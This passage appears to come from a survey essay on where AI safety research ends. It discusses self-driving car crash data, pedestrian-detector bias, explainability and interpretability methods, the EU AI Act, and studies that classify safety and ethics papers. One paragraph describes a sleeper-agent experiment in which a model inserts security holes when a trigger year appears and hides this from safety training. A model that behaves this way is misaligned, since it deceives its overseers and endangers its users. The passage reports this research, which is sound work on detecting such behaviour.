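The figures also leave out freeways and don't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. They combine every version of the software, so a bad update could be hard to see in the average. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but other researchers can check it because the crash reports are public and the company releases its mileage.

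There is also too little data to compare deaths separately. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has covered. In January 2026, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". That now seems too cautious about injuries on Waymo's streets, where the difference is very large. It is still a fair answer for deaths, and for companies such as Tesla and Zoox, whose cars run on different software.

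A low crash rate doesn't prove that a car is safe enough, as Waymo acknowledges. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses while it was collecting these figures. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. The table would count these violations only if the car hit someone. American regulators are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

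*What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) proposes treating safety as a set of constraints that a car must satisfy together, rather than as a total risk to minimize. In a 2024 paper, Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued that driverless cars must also meet legal and ethical constraints. On this view, a company cannot offset illegal driving near school buses with fewer crashes at intersections. This approach fits how people judge human drivers, who can lose their licence for reckless driving even if they have never hurt anyone.

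### Reasons to leave this work out of AI safety research

A self-driving car has one task, and its engineers can define failure fairly precisely. They don't have to ask whether the car is pretending to drive well during tests or might copy itself to another computer. Researchers who think of AI safety as the study of capable systems with goals of their own will find little about such systems in a car safety standard, such as one on brakes.

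Crashes are also visible and limited in scale. Police, insurers and relatives notice them, and engineers can repair the software before the next one. This is a good reason for different methods, but one fault can still cause many crashes. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so an update can give thousands of cars the same fault overnight. Einarsson and colleagues point out that total harm grows with the fleet unless the accident rate falls. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles.

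People who want to concentrate on neglected problems can also argue that road safety already has regulators, investigators and companies with a strong reason to avoid crashes. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the woman's death, and Uber closed its Tempe operation and later sold the whole division. But commercial pressure had also led Uber to put only one operator in each car. Regulators prevented little in 2018, when federal safety reports were voluntary and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing cars with an operator inside. These institutions now give researchers far more to work with than they have for chatbots, but they don't make the research unnecessary.

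Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* calls a language model that arranges words fundamentally different from a machine that drives on public roads, because driving puts lives at stake. This is an argument for stricter rules on cars. It would be odd to use it to exclude self-driving cars from AI safety, since they are the technology more likely to kill someone today.

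### Reasons to include it

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, stresses what the technologies have in common. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that language models and self-driving cars both make statistical guesses, whether about the next word or the next turn of the wheel. Neither understands the situation as a person would. She also warns that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with coding mistakes, and the rules Uber wrote for its braking system are a good example. She says the difference is that a language model may produce nonsense while a car can kill. That contrast has weakened now that companies use language models as agents that act with little supervision.

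Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on distribution shift. Streets change after engineers collect their training data, as cities dig up roads and new kinds of vehicle appear. In San Francisco in 2023, a car from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software could recognize buses but mishandled this arrangement of one, and kept predicting the movement of the front half after the rear half had blocked it from view.

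Self-driving cars also provide evidence on human oversight, which many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on. Uber's operator had three weeks of training, a clear view and a simple instruction, and she still missed the one event that required her to act. Waymo's remote assistant made a different mistake, wrongly telling a car that a school bus had no active signals. An engineer who approves an AI agent's actions all day, like Uber's operator, works through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. If a plan depends on that engineer catching a rare failure, research on drivers is a reason to test the engineer as well as the model.

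Driverless cars also provide data from ordinary use. AI safety researchers usually study models in tests they designed themselves, and they seldom know how often a failure occurs outside them. Car companies must report driverless crashes to the government, and Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. Nobody has equally good figures for harmful advice from chatbots.

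These are reasons for AI safety researchers to read the work, but they could read it and still call it car engineering. The case for including it in the field is strongest for problems that cars share with other AI systems, such as recognizing unfamiliar situations, and weakest for problems that would exist without any AI, such as interference between two radars on the same frequency.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

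General-purpose models have no fixed operating conditions. Koopman notes that the usual definition of a safety case refers to "a given operating environment", and that even roads fit this description badly because they change and unexpected things happen on them. For a chatbot, the given environment would be almost anything a person can type.

Habli considers hazard analysis difficult but feasible for a system with one purpose. An engineer can estimate how often there is fog and work out what a car would hit if it misread a "slow down" sign in it. But an engineer can't determine the consequences of a chatbot's wrong answer without knowing who asked and what they did next.

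A company can recover some of this by narrowing the use. If a hospital uses a model only to summarize patients' records, its engineers can define an operational design domain, list the ways a summary might mislead a doctor and test each one. This doesn't help with the original model, which other people will use for other things.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose borrowing a technique called a safety filter, which checks each action before the system takes it and changes the action if it could lead to disaster later. For example, a car at speed v that can brake at rate a needs a clear distance of more than v²/(2a) ahead of it. If accelerating would leave the car without that distance, the filter makes it brake instead.

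Their example for chatbots is a child who asks for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests heating it in a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A filter would predict this and change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the conversation as a system in which the next state of the world depends on the present one and on what both parties do:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), AI's action, person's action)

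The AI system should choose only actions after which it can still prevent serious harm, whatever the person might conceivably do. This approach, like Koopman's, treats safety as a constraint. The system should try to serve people's values as well as it can, but must always meet their critical needs.

The function f is harder to specify for a conversation than for a car. Most of a car's f comes from physics, but a conversation's requires predicting how people react to words. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models can learn to simulate these reactions. They also acknowledge that, as with robots, a filter that assumes the worst about everyone makes the system too cautious to be useful. Just as a car would hardly move if it allowed for every pedestrian to leap into the road, a chatbot would never give a recipe if it allowed for every possible misuse.

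AI safety may be able to borrow institutions from car safety more easily than equations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first *International AI Safety Report*, objects that the report treats safety mainly as a technical problem. It points out that safety standards and practices for new technologies have often taken decades to mature, and considers them long overdue for software. Cars and air travel became safer partly through better components, but also because investigators published what went wrong and regulators could order recalls.

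The history of road safety supports this. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked car makers for selling dangerous designs while the industry blamed drivers, and Congress passed a vehicle safety law the next year. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title replaces speed with a common measure of a model's accuracy, applies a version of Nader's criticism to AI companies and argues that AI safety should concentrate on harms happening now, which fall most heavily on marginalized groups, and should judge a model as one part of a larger system. Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing also draw on the history of road safety in *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), but they focus on safety practices that communities developed themselves.

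The analogy works best for harms that people can see and count. Nader could point to past crashes, and regulators could wait for a pattern before acting. Researchers who fear an irreversible catastrophe would have to learn from near misses, as good safety engineers also prefer to do.

### Pedestrians whom the software misses

Einarsson and colleagues class self-driving car crashes as harm to individuals, with no inherent bias against any group. Studies of pedestrian detectors, the software that finds people in camera images, suggest that this classification is too simple. If a detector misses children more often than adults, the difference is both unfair and physically dangerous.

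The evidence about children is the most consistent. In 2019 Martim Brandão tested 24 leading detectors on a standard set of photographs and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four sets of images and again found a significant bias against children. The share of children missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults. Children are smaller, so they cover fewer pixels, and they may also be rarer in the training data.

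The evidence on skin colour is less settled. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern reported in 2019 that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, originally reported that detection was 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people. News reports repeated that figure. The revised version, under the new title, found balanced performance for the two groups overall. The figure for children barely changed, from 19.67% to 20.14%. The revised version also reports that detection at night was worse for women than for men.

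Anyone who cites the skin-colour result should therefore say which version it comes from. All these studies tested published research models on single images, but a driverless car may combine many images with radar and laser measurements. Such a car could detect everyone equally well, or it could have gaps of its own. Waymo's crash comparison doesn't separate injured children from injured adults, so it can't be used to tell whether the company's cars detect both equally well.

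A safety engineer and a fairness researcher would both start by comparing the share of people the detector misses in each group, but they might disagree about the remedy. Making the detector worse for adults could close the gap, which would satisfy a measure of equality but kill more people. Adding a laser sensor that detects children better would reduce the total danger but might leave a gap. A child in the road at night needs the car to detect her in time to stop, and that depends on the miss rate for children, the car's speed and whether anything else will brake if the software fails.

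## The border with explainability research

If a pedestrian detector misses children, its engineers and the parents of an injured child will both want to know why, but they need different kinds of explanation. Explainability researchers work on both kinds, and people disagree about how much of that work is AI safety research.

### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank approves every applicant who scores at least 30 on this model:

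score = income − debts − 8 × max(0, p + c − 1)

Income and debts are in thousands of dollars. The variable p is 1 for applicants in certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else, and c is 1 for applicants whose credit record is shorter than two years. The last term subtracts eight points for applicants with both characteristics. Real models are far too large to read like this, so people need other ways to explain them.

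One applicant earns $45,000, owes $10,000, lives in one of those postcodes and has a short credit record. She scores 45 − 10 − 8 = 27, and the bank refuses her. A typical applicant with an income of $50,000, the same debts and neither characteristic scores 40.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines feature attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each input. Here it would divide the 13-point difference between the two applicants among the inputs. The simplest method is occlusion, which replaces one input at a time and records how the output changes. With a photograph, researchers cover one region after another with a grey square.

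Lundberg and Lee proposed a more elaborate method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It comes from game theory and treats the inputs as players who produced a result together. Starting from the typical applicant, it switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one by one, and averages each input's effect over every possible order:

contribution of input i = average over all orders of [score just after switching i − score just before]

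Switching the postcode doesn't change the score if the credit record is still typical, and lowers it by eight points if the record isn't, so the average drop is four points. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for them.

| Method | Income | Postcode | Credit record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −5 | −8 | −8 | −21 |
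| SHAP | −5 | −4 | −4 | −13 |
| LIME | −5 | −4 to −8 | −4 to −8 | −13 to −21 |

LIME's result depends on how much weight it gives to copies that closely resemble the real application. Saliency maps instead use the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each input. For an image, this produces a heat map of the pixels that matter most.

Each of these results is calculated correctly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that eight well-known methods, including these, approximate a model's behaviour near one input, but differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the error. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adds that researchers have not agreed on what a correct explanation would be. The bank could therefore tell the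 applicant that her postcode lowered her score by four points or by eight, and defend either number.

The bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $3,000 more, owed $3,000 less, lived in another postcode or had a longer credit record. Each of these four statements is true on its own, and a bank that wants to avoid an argument about postcodes will send her the one about income. But if she changed jobs to earn the extra money, a model that counted time with an employer might still refuse her.

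### Looking inside the model

SHAP would give this applicant the same numbers if the model subtracted four points for the postcode and four for the short record. But someone with the postcode and a long credit record would lose four points under that simpler model and none under the real one. An accurate explanation of one decision can therefore fail to show how the model computed it.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a model computes its output. Suppose the bank's model is a small neural network in which one unit computes max(0, p + c − 1). The bank's engineers look at which applicants activate this unit and find that most of them recently moved to the country. They could also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts recent immigration from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the model may not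 be using it. To find out, the engineers can set the unit to zero and run the application again. The applicant's score rises to 35, so the unit caused her rejection.

Large networks are seldom this tidy. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations v as a combination of directions d from a large dictionary:

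v ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Its training penalizes both errors in the copy and large values of f, so only a few values of f are nonzero for any one input. Researchers then examine which texts activate each direction and try to name the concept it represents. They have extracted millions of these features from language models.

A circuit is a group of components that carries out a task together. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, which help a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". These heads locate an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came after it.

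These methods have serious limits too. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may find one route by which a model produces a behaviour and miss others. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word), but an AI agent may produce many thousands of tokens in one task. When researchers disable a component they have found, other components sometimes take over its function. The bank could remove its unit, retrain the model and find that the new version infers immigration from something else.

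### Drawing the line by audience

The applicant needs a short, true statement about her own case, such as "with $3,000 more income, we would have approved you." She can use it without knowing what a hidden unit is. It is of little use to the engineers, who need to know how the model treats everyone before they can change it. This difference may seem to place explanations for affected people in explainability research and explanations for developers in AI safety.

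But developers also use saliency maps and SHAP to find bugs, and the applicant's lawyer would want to know about the hidden unit, since a penalty that falls mainly on recent immigrants may be illegal. The audience affects how someone should write an explanation more than which field should produce it.

### Drawing the line by purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify explainability research by its purpose. They discuss algorithmic recourse, which uses counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision and perhaps challenge it. These explanations can be too incomplete to help anyone improve the model, and they may be valuable even if they reduce no harm. Under the broad definition, research aimed only at recourse is therefore not AI safety, but most mechanistic interpretability is, because it is meant to make models easier to correct.

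Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that recourse does not *necessarily* aim to reduce harm, though often it will. If the refusal was a mistake, an explanation that helps the applicant overturn it spares her the consequences. Enough complaints about the same postcode could lead the bank to the hidden unit. Some mechanistic research, however, has nothing to do with harm. Barez and colleagues cite scientific curiosity as one reason for doing it, and mention the hope of learning new ideas from models that play chess or Go. Its purpose puts that work outside AI safety, even though it uses the same tools.

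Medicine has a well-known case where an explanation prevented harm. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. A program that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home. The researchers had a more accurate neural network but decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar rules it had learned. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues published a model for the same problem that graphs the effect of each input, so that doctors can find such a pattern and remove it.

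Safety engineers have since used explanations more formally. In 2022 Yan Jia, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues studied a program that advises doctors on when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator. They used explainability methods to produce evidence for a safety case, for instance about whether the program relied on measurements that made clinical sense. They concluded that the methods were valuable but not sufficient by themselves. A doctor could use the same kind of explanation to question a single recommendation. The study is explainability research by its methods, and also AI safety research under the engineering and broad definitions, because bad advice about a ventilator can kill a patient.

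### Drawing the line by method

Explainability and mechanistic interpretability might still differ in technique. Zhang and colleagues compared them and found mostly the same techniques, applied to different things:

| Technique | Applied to a model's inputs | Applied to its internal components |
|---|---|---|
| Change one thing and watch the output | Occlusion | Causal tracing |
| Average the effect over many combinations | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
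| Use gradients | Saliency maps | Attribution patching |
| Fit a simple linear model | LIME | COAR |

The remaining difference is between studying inputs and studying internals, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. Barez and colleagues call research mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish causes. By that definition, the bank's probe is not mechanistic until somebody switches off the unit. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that others use the word for any study of a model's internals, for anything produced by a particular community, or for all interpretability research. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic but did not give that label to the paper he credited for the technique.

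Even a firm distinction between methods would not determine what counts as safety research. The experiment that removed gender bias from a classifier of professors and nurses used a mechanistic method, but gender bias is a standard subject in fairness research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and counted both older explainability work and mechanistic interpretability as AI safety, whereas Silva and Oduro sorted such papers by the kind of system they explained.

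### Explanations of models that know nothing

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, who had helped propose equalized odds, published a simple test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". They took a trained image classifier and replaced what it had learned with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could not recognize anything. If a saliency map depends on what the model has learned, it should change completely. Maps made from plain gradients did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces especially crisp maps, hardly changed. They still outlined the object in the photograph, much as a program that only detects edges would.

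Anyone who judged those maps by eye would have trusted them. The result showed that an explanation isn't good just because it looks right, though some saliency methods did pass. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the paper among the influential works on monitoring AI systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe place it among several studies that made researchers doubt saliency methods just before mechanistic interpretability got its name.

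The newer methods have a similar weakness. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, because the experiments lacked proper comparisons. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. The resulting features scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A feature with a convincing name may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model learned. Comparing results with a random model helps to catch this, as does changing a feature to see whether the output changes.

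Gradients are popular again. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now use them to quickly estimate which components of a model matter, and can then check the most promising ones with slower experiments.

### Two communities with the same tools

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his work on circuits apart from other interpretability research, most of which dealt with image classifiers and relied on saliency maps. The difference was real in computer vision. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other researchers had been studying the insides of networks for years. Those researchers had held their own popular workshop since 2018, and were already using probes, tracing the behaviour of single neurons and debating whether their results were causal.

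The newcomers often came from outside language research, and many wanted to understand models because they feared an AI catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums or talked in private chat groups, and some argued against publishing at all because it might help companies build dangerous systems. Many established researchers did not know this community existed.

When the two groups met, the older one complained that the newer one was repeating its work. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The history of activation patching suggests the complaint had some merit. Nanda's guide traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had used it on neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both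 studied language models before the newcomers arrived, share the complaint but also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular. By 2024 many established researchers were calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that word.

Neither group was mainly trying to explain decisions to loan applicants. The older group grew out of linguistics and wanted to know, for example, whether a network represents grammar. The split between them therefore isn't one between explanations for the public and explanations for developers, and it is weak evidence that safety research needs its own methods.

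More recent work treats mechanistic interpretability as a continuation of earlier research. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as an extension of explainable AI's earlier agenda. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, trace sparse autoencoders back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. Many newcomers were drawn to the field by the belief that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

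### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used the system. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

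It is unclear whether a refused credit applicant can use the right in Article 86 before December 2, 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the European Union amended the Act that summer with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in response to delays in technical standards and national enforcement. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for one group of high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, apply only from December 2, 2027. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists credit scoring in this group.

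Once the right applies, the bank could probably satisfy it with a letter that explains how the score affected the decision and names her income, debts, postcode and credit record. The article doesn't mention hidden units. It covers a single past decision, and the affected person has to know about that decision and ask for an explanation.

People who oversee a highly capable model need to know what it will do in situations that have not come up yet. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better. A user whose prompt gave the year as 2023 could have received an accurate explanation of why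 the model wrote a particular line without learning that it would insert security holes if the year changed to 2024.

Simple probes on the model's activations did much better, scoring above 99% at predicting whether the hidden behaviour was about to start, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, and behaviour that arises by accident may be harder to find. The probes also only detected the behaviour, so somebody still had to work out how to remove it.

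## How separate the research communities are

Several teams have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by counting papers and examining who co-authors with whom. Few papers are labeled by field, so the teams had to classify them first, and much of what they found depended on the rules they used.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, nine of them general conferences on machine learning or language processing and three specializing in ethics or trustworthy machine learning. They kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to check the 11,831 matches and discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

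The keywords needed this check because they produced many false positives. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%, and 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The language model did much better, agreeing with one human annotator on 91% of 120 decisions and with another on 94%.

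To decide which field a paper belonged to, however, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords:

score = safety keywords found / all keywords found

Each paper has a score from 0 (purely ethics) to 1 (purely safety). Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell between the two extremes. Each author's score combines the scores of all their papers.

They then built a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. Their main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same field. With two groups of similar size, that share would be about half if authors chose their co-authors regardless of field.

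### How the keywords sort the authors

Some of this homophily comes from the scoring. If two researchers' only papers in the collection are two they wrote together, they get the same score whatever the papers are about, so their link always counts as a link within one field. Their collaboration is used both to assign them to a field and as evidence that they prefer to work within it.

The problem is worst for "pure" authors. Pure safety authors have no papers with an ethics keyword, and pure ethics authors have none with a safety keyword. If one of each wrote a paper together, its keywords would put at least one of them in the mixed group. The method therefore cannot find direct links between the two pure groups, however often safety and ethics researchers work together.

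Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but 51% of the authors in their network are mixed. Their other figures, 73.5% homophily for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, are what one would get by assigning everyone, including the mixed authors, to one of two groups. If they did this, the 83.1% includes many people who have used the vocabulary of both fields. This is weak evidence that those people work in both fields, because the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation".

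Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels among the authors 1,000 times and found that homophily in the real network was far higher than chance would explain. But shuffling also removes the similarity that co-authors get from sharing a score, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that similarity. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

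### The authors who connect the fields

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most connections appear on 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two random versions, one with the field labels shuffled and one with the links rewired at random while keeping each author's number of links.

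| Share of chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 88.1% is much less striking when compared with the result for shuffled labels, because the top 5% would appear on 86.4% of the chains even between two random groups of authors. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to their share. Removing the best-connected authors also lowers the share about as much with shuffled labels as with the real ones, though Roytburg and Miller cite the large drop as their reason for calling the connection between the fields extremely fragile.

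The distance measure in Roytburg and Miller's preprint shows a modest separation between safety and ethics authors. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the preprint's appendix reports that only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, against 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author, so ethics researchers also seem to be poorly connected to one another.

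### Sorting by definition

Silva and Oduro sorted their 69,290 papers using written definitions instead of keywords. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases. A second model then classified the ethics or safety concern in each paper as a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which reduced the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 and the ethics papers from 5,202 to 4,226.

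They took their definition of safety from the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which makes it close to the narrow definition. For borderline papers they gave the models these rules:

| Subject of the paper | Class |
|---|---|
| Social bias in a language model | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models |
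| How models represent things or reason, even very small models | Safety |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Ethics |
| Training methods that protect privacy | Ethics |
| Attacks that extract training data from a large language model | Safety |
| Robustness of a single-purpose vision model against attacks | Reliability |
| Robustness of a language model or agent against attacks | Safety |

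Any such list puts some closely related work in different fields. Under these rules, a researcher who extracts private data from a chatbot is doing safety research, while a colleague who trains models not to leak it is doing ethics research.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro gave a sample of papers to a language model from another company, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as ethics or safety. The weakest label was the one for side notes. The models agreed on it 85% of the time, but since most papers pass this test, they would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

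κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here observed agreement is 85% and chance agreement is about 72%, so κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which is only moderate. κ was 0.89 for the first decision and 0.70 for whether a paper mentions social harm.

One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On the side-note label, the researcher agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first decision, the researcher agreed with it in only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. These checks suggest that the models applied the definitions fairly consistently. They don't test the definitions themselves, because the second model and the researcher used the same ones.

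### The same papers under two definitions

The two studies drew on many of the same conferences, so Silva and Oduro could look up how their own first-stage labels compared with Roytburg and Miller's. They matched 4,317 papers by title:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
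| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Silva and Oduro agree with Roytburg and Miller about ethics, but they classify as safety barely a quarter of the papers that Roytburg and Miller do. Roytburg and Miller follow the "ML safety" agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues and count robustness as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most robustness work under reliability. The papers that Silva and Oduro put in general machine learning often use safety words in another sense. For instance, "conservative" reinforcement learning is a technical method for training a system cautiously.

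Suppose researchers make a pedestrian detector more reliable in fog. By their own definitions, Roytburg and Miller would correctly classify the paper as safety research because it is about robustness, while Silva and Oduro would correctly classify it as reliability research because the detector is a vision model with a single purpose. The paper would also be safety research under the engineering definition, since a detector that fails in fog can kill someone.

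The percentages make it possible to count the same 4,317 papers in different ways:

| Definition | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller, who count explainability as safety | 2,226 | 2,091 |
| Silva and Oduro | about 680 | about 1,940 |
| Silva and Oduro, with reliability added to safety | about 1,510 | about 1,940 |

Safety is slightly larger than ethics under Roytburg and Miller's definition, but about a third of its size under Silva and Oduro's. Both definitions are applied to the same papers, so they can explain the difference without anyone having misread a paper. These figures don't show how many safety papers exist, because the matched set contains only papers that passed Roytburg and Miller's filters. It also leaves out the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, whose proceedings Roytburg and Miller could not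 yet include.

The classifications disagree mostly on papers from general conferences. They agree on 96.6% of the papers from FAccT, the main fairness conference, but on only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Submitting a paper to FAccT largely identifies its field. A NeurIPS paper on robustness might interest people who build cars, chatbots or weather models, so whoever classifies it has to decide which field it belongs to.

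The choice of definition also changes what the 83.1% means. If most of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers are about robustness, explanation and general technical problems, their network mainly shows how far ethics researchers are from a large part of technical machine learning, where many people may never have thought about an AI catastrophe. The network doesn't measure the distance between ethics researchers and researchers who work on catastrophe, which could be larger or smaller.

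### How much safety research has grown

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers. The sharpest proportional rise in safety papers was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

Some of this growth may come from the rules for classifying borderline papers. Work on attacks counts as reliability if the target is a single-purpose vision model and as safety if it is a language model. A researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would therefore appear to have joined the field, although their work had changed little. Papers on such attacks and defences against them make up 549 of the 2,182 safety papers, so the rule is unlikely to explain all of the growth.

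In 2025 there were only 69 more safety papers than ethics papers, a difference too small to rely on because both totals depend on the weakest label. The difference is much clearer at the general conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

### What safety papers say about harm

The gap between the 11% of safety papers and the 78% of ethics papers that mention harm to people also depends on the coding rules. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk, or only "harmful content", does not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction might not count. Ethics papers are by definition about harm to people and groups, so their high figure is not surprising.

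The differences within safety research are more informative, because the same rule applies to all of it. Harm to people comes up in 2% of interpretability papers, 22% of red-teaming papers and 46% of papers on auditing and outside evaluation. Safety and ethics papers also use different methods. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and 1% include a study of people, compared with 10%. Someone trained in one field would often have trouble judging the other's evidence, which may keep the fields apart as much as any dispute about priorities.

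Silva and Oduro count 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, and conclude that the risks used to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. But their data lists only one main topic per paper and puts the 113 papers on supervising very capable systems in a separate category. The count also leaves out company reports, such as Anthropic's 2025 assessment of whether its own models might commit sabotage.

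### Sorting by search term and by institution

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, then removed those that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI or that applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 of 2,783 papers.

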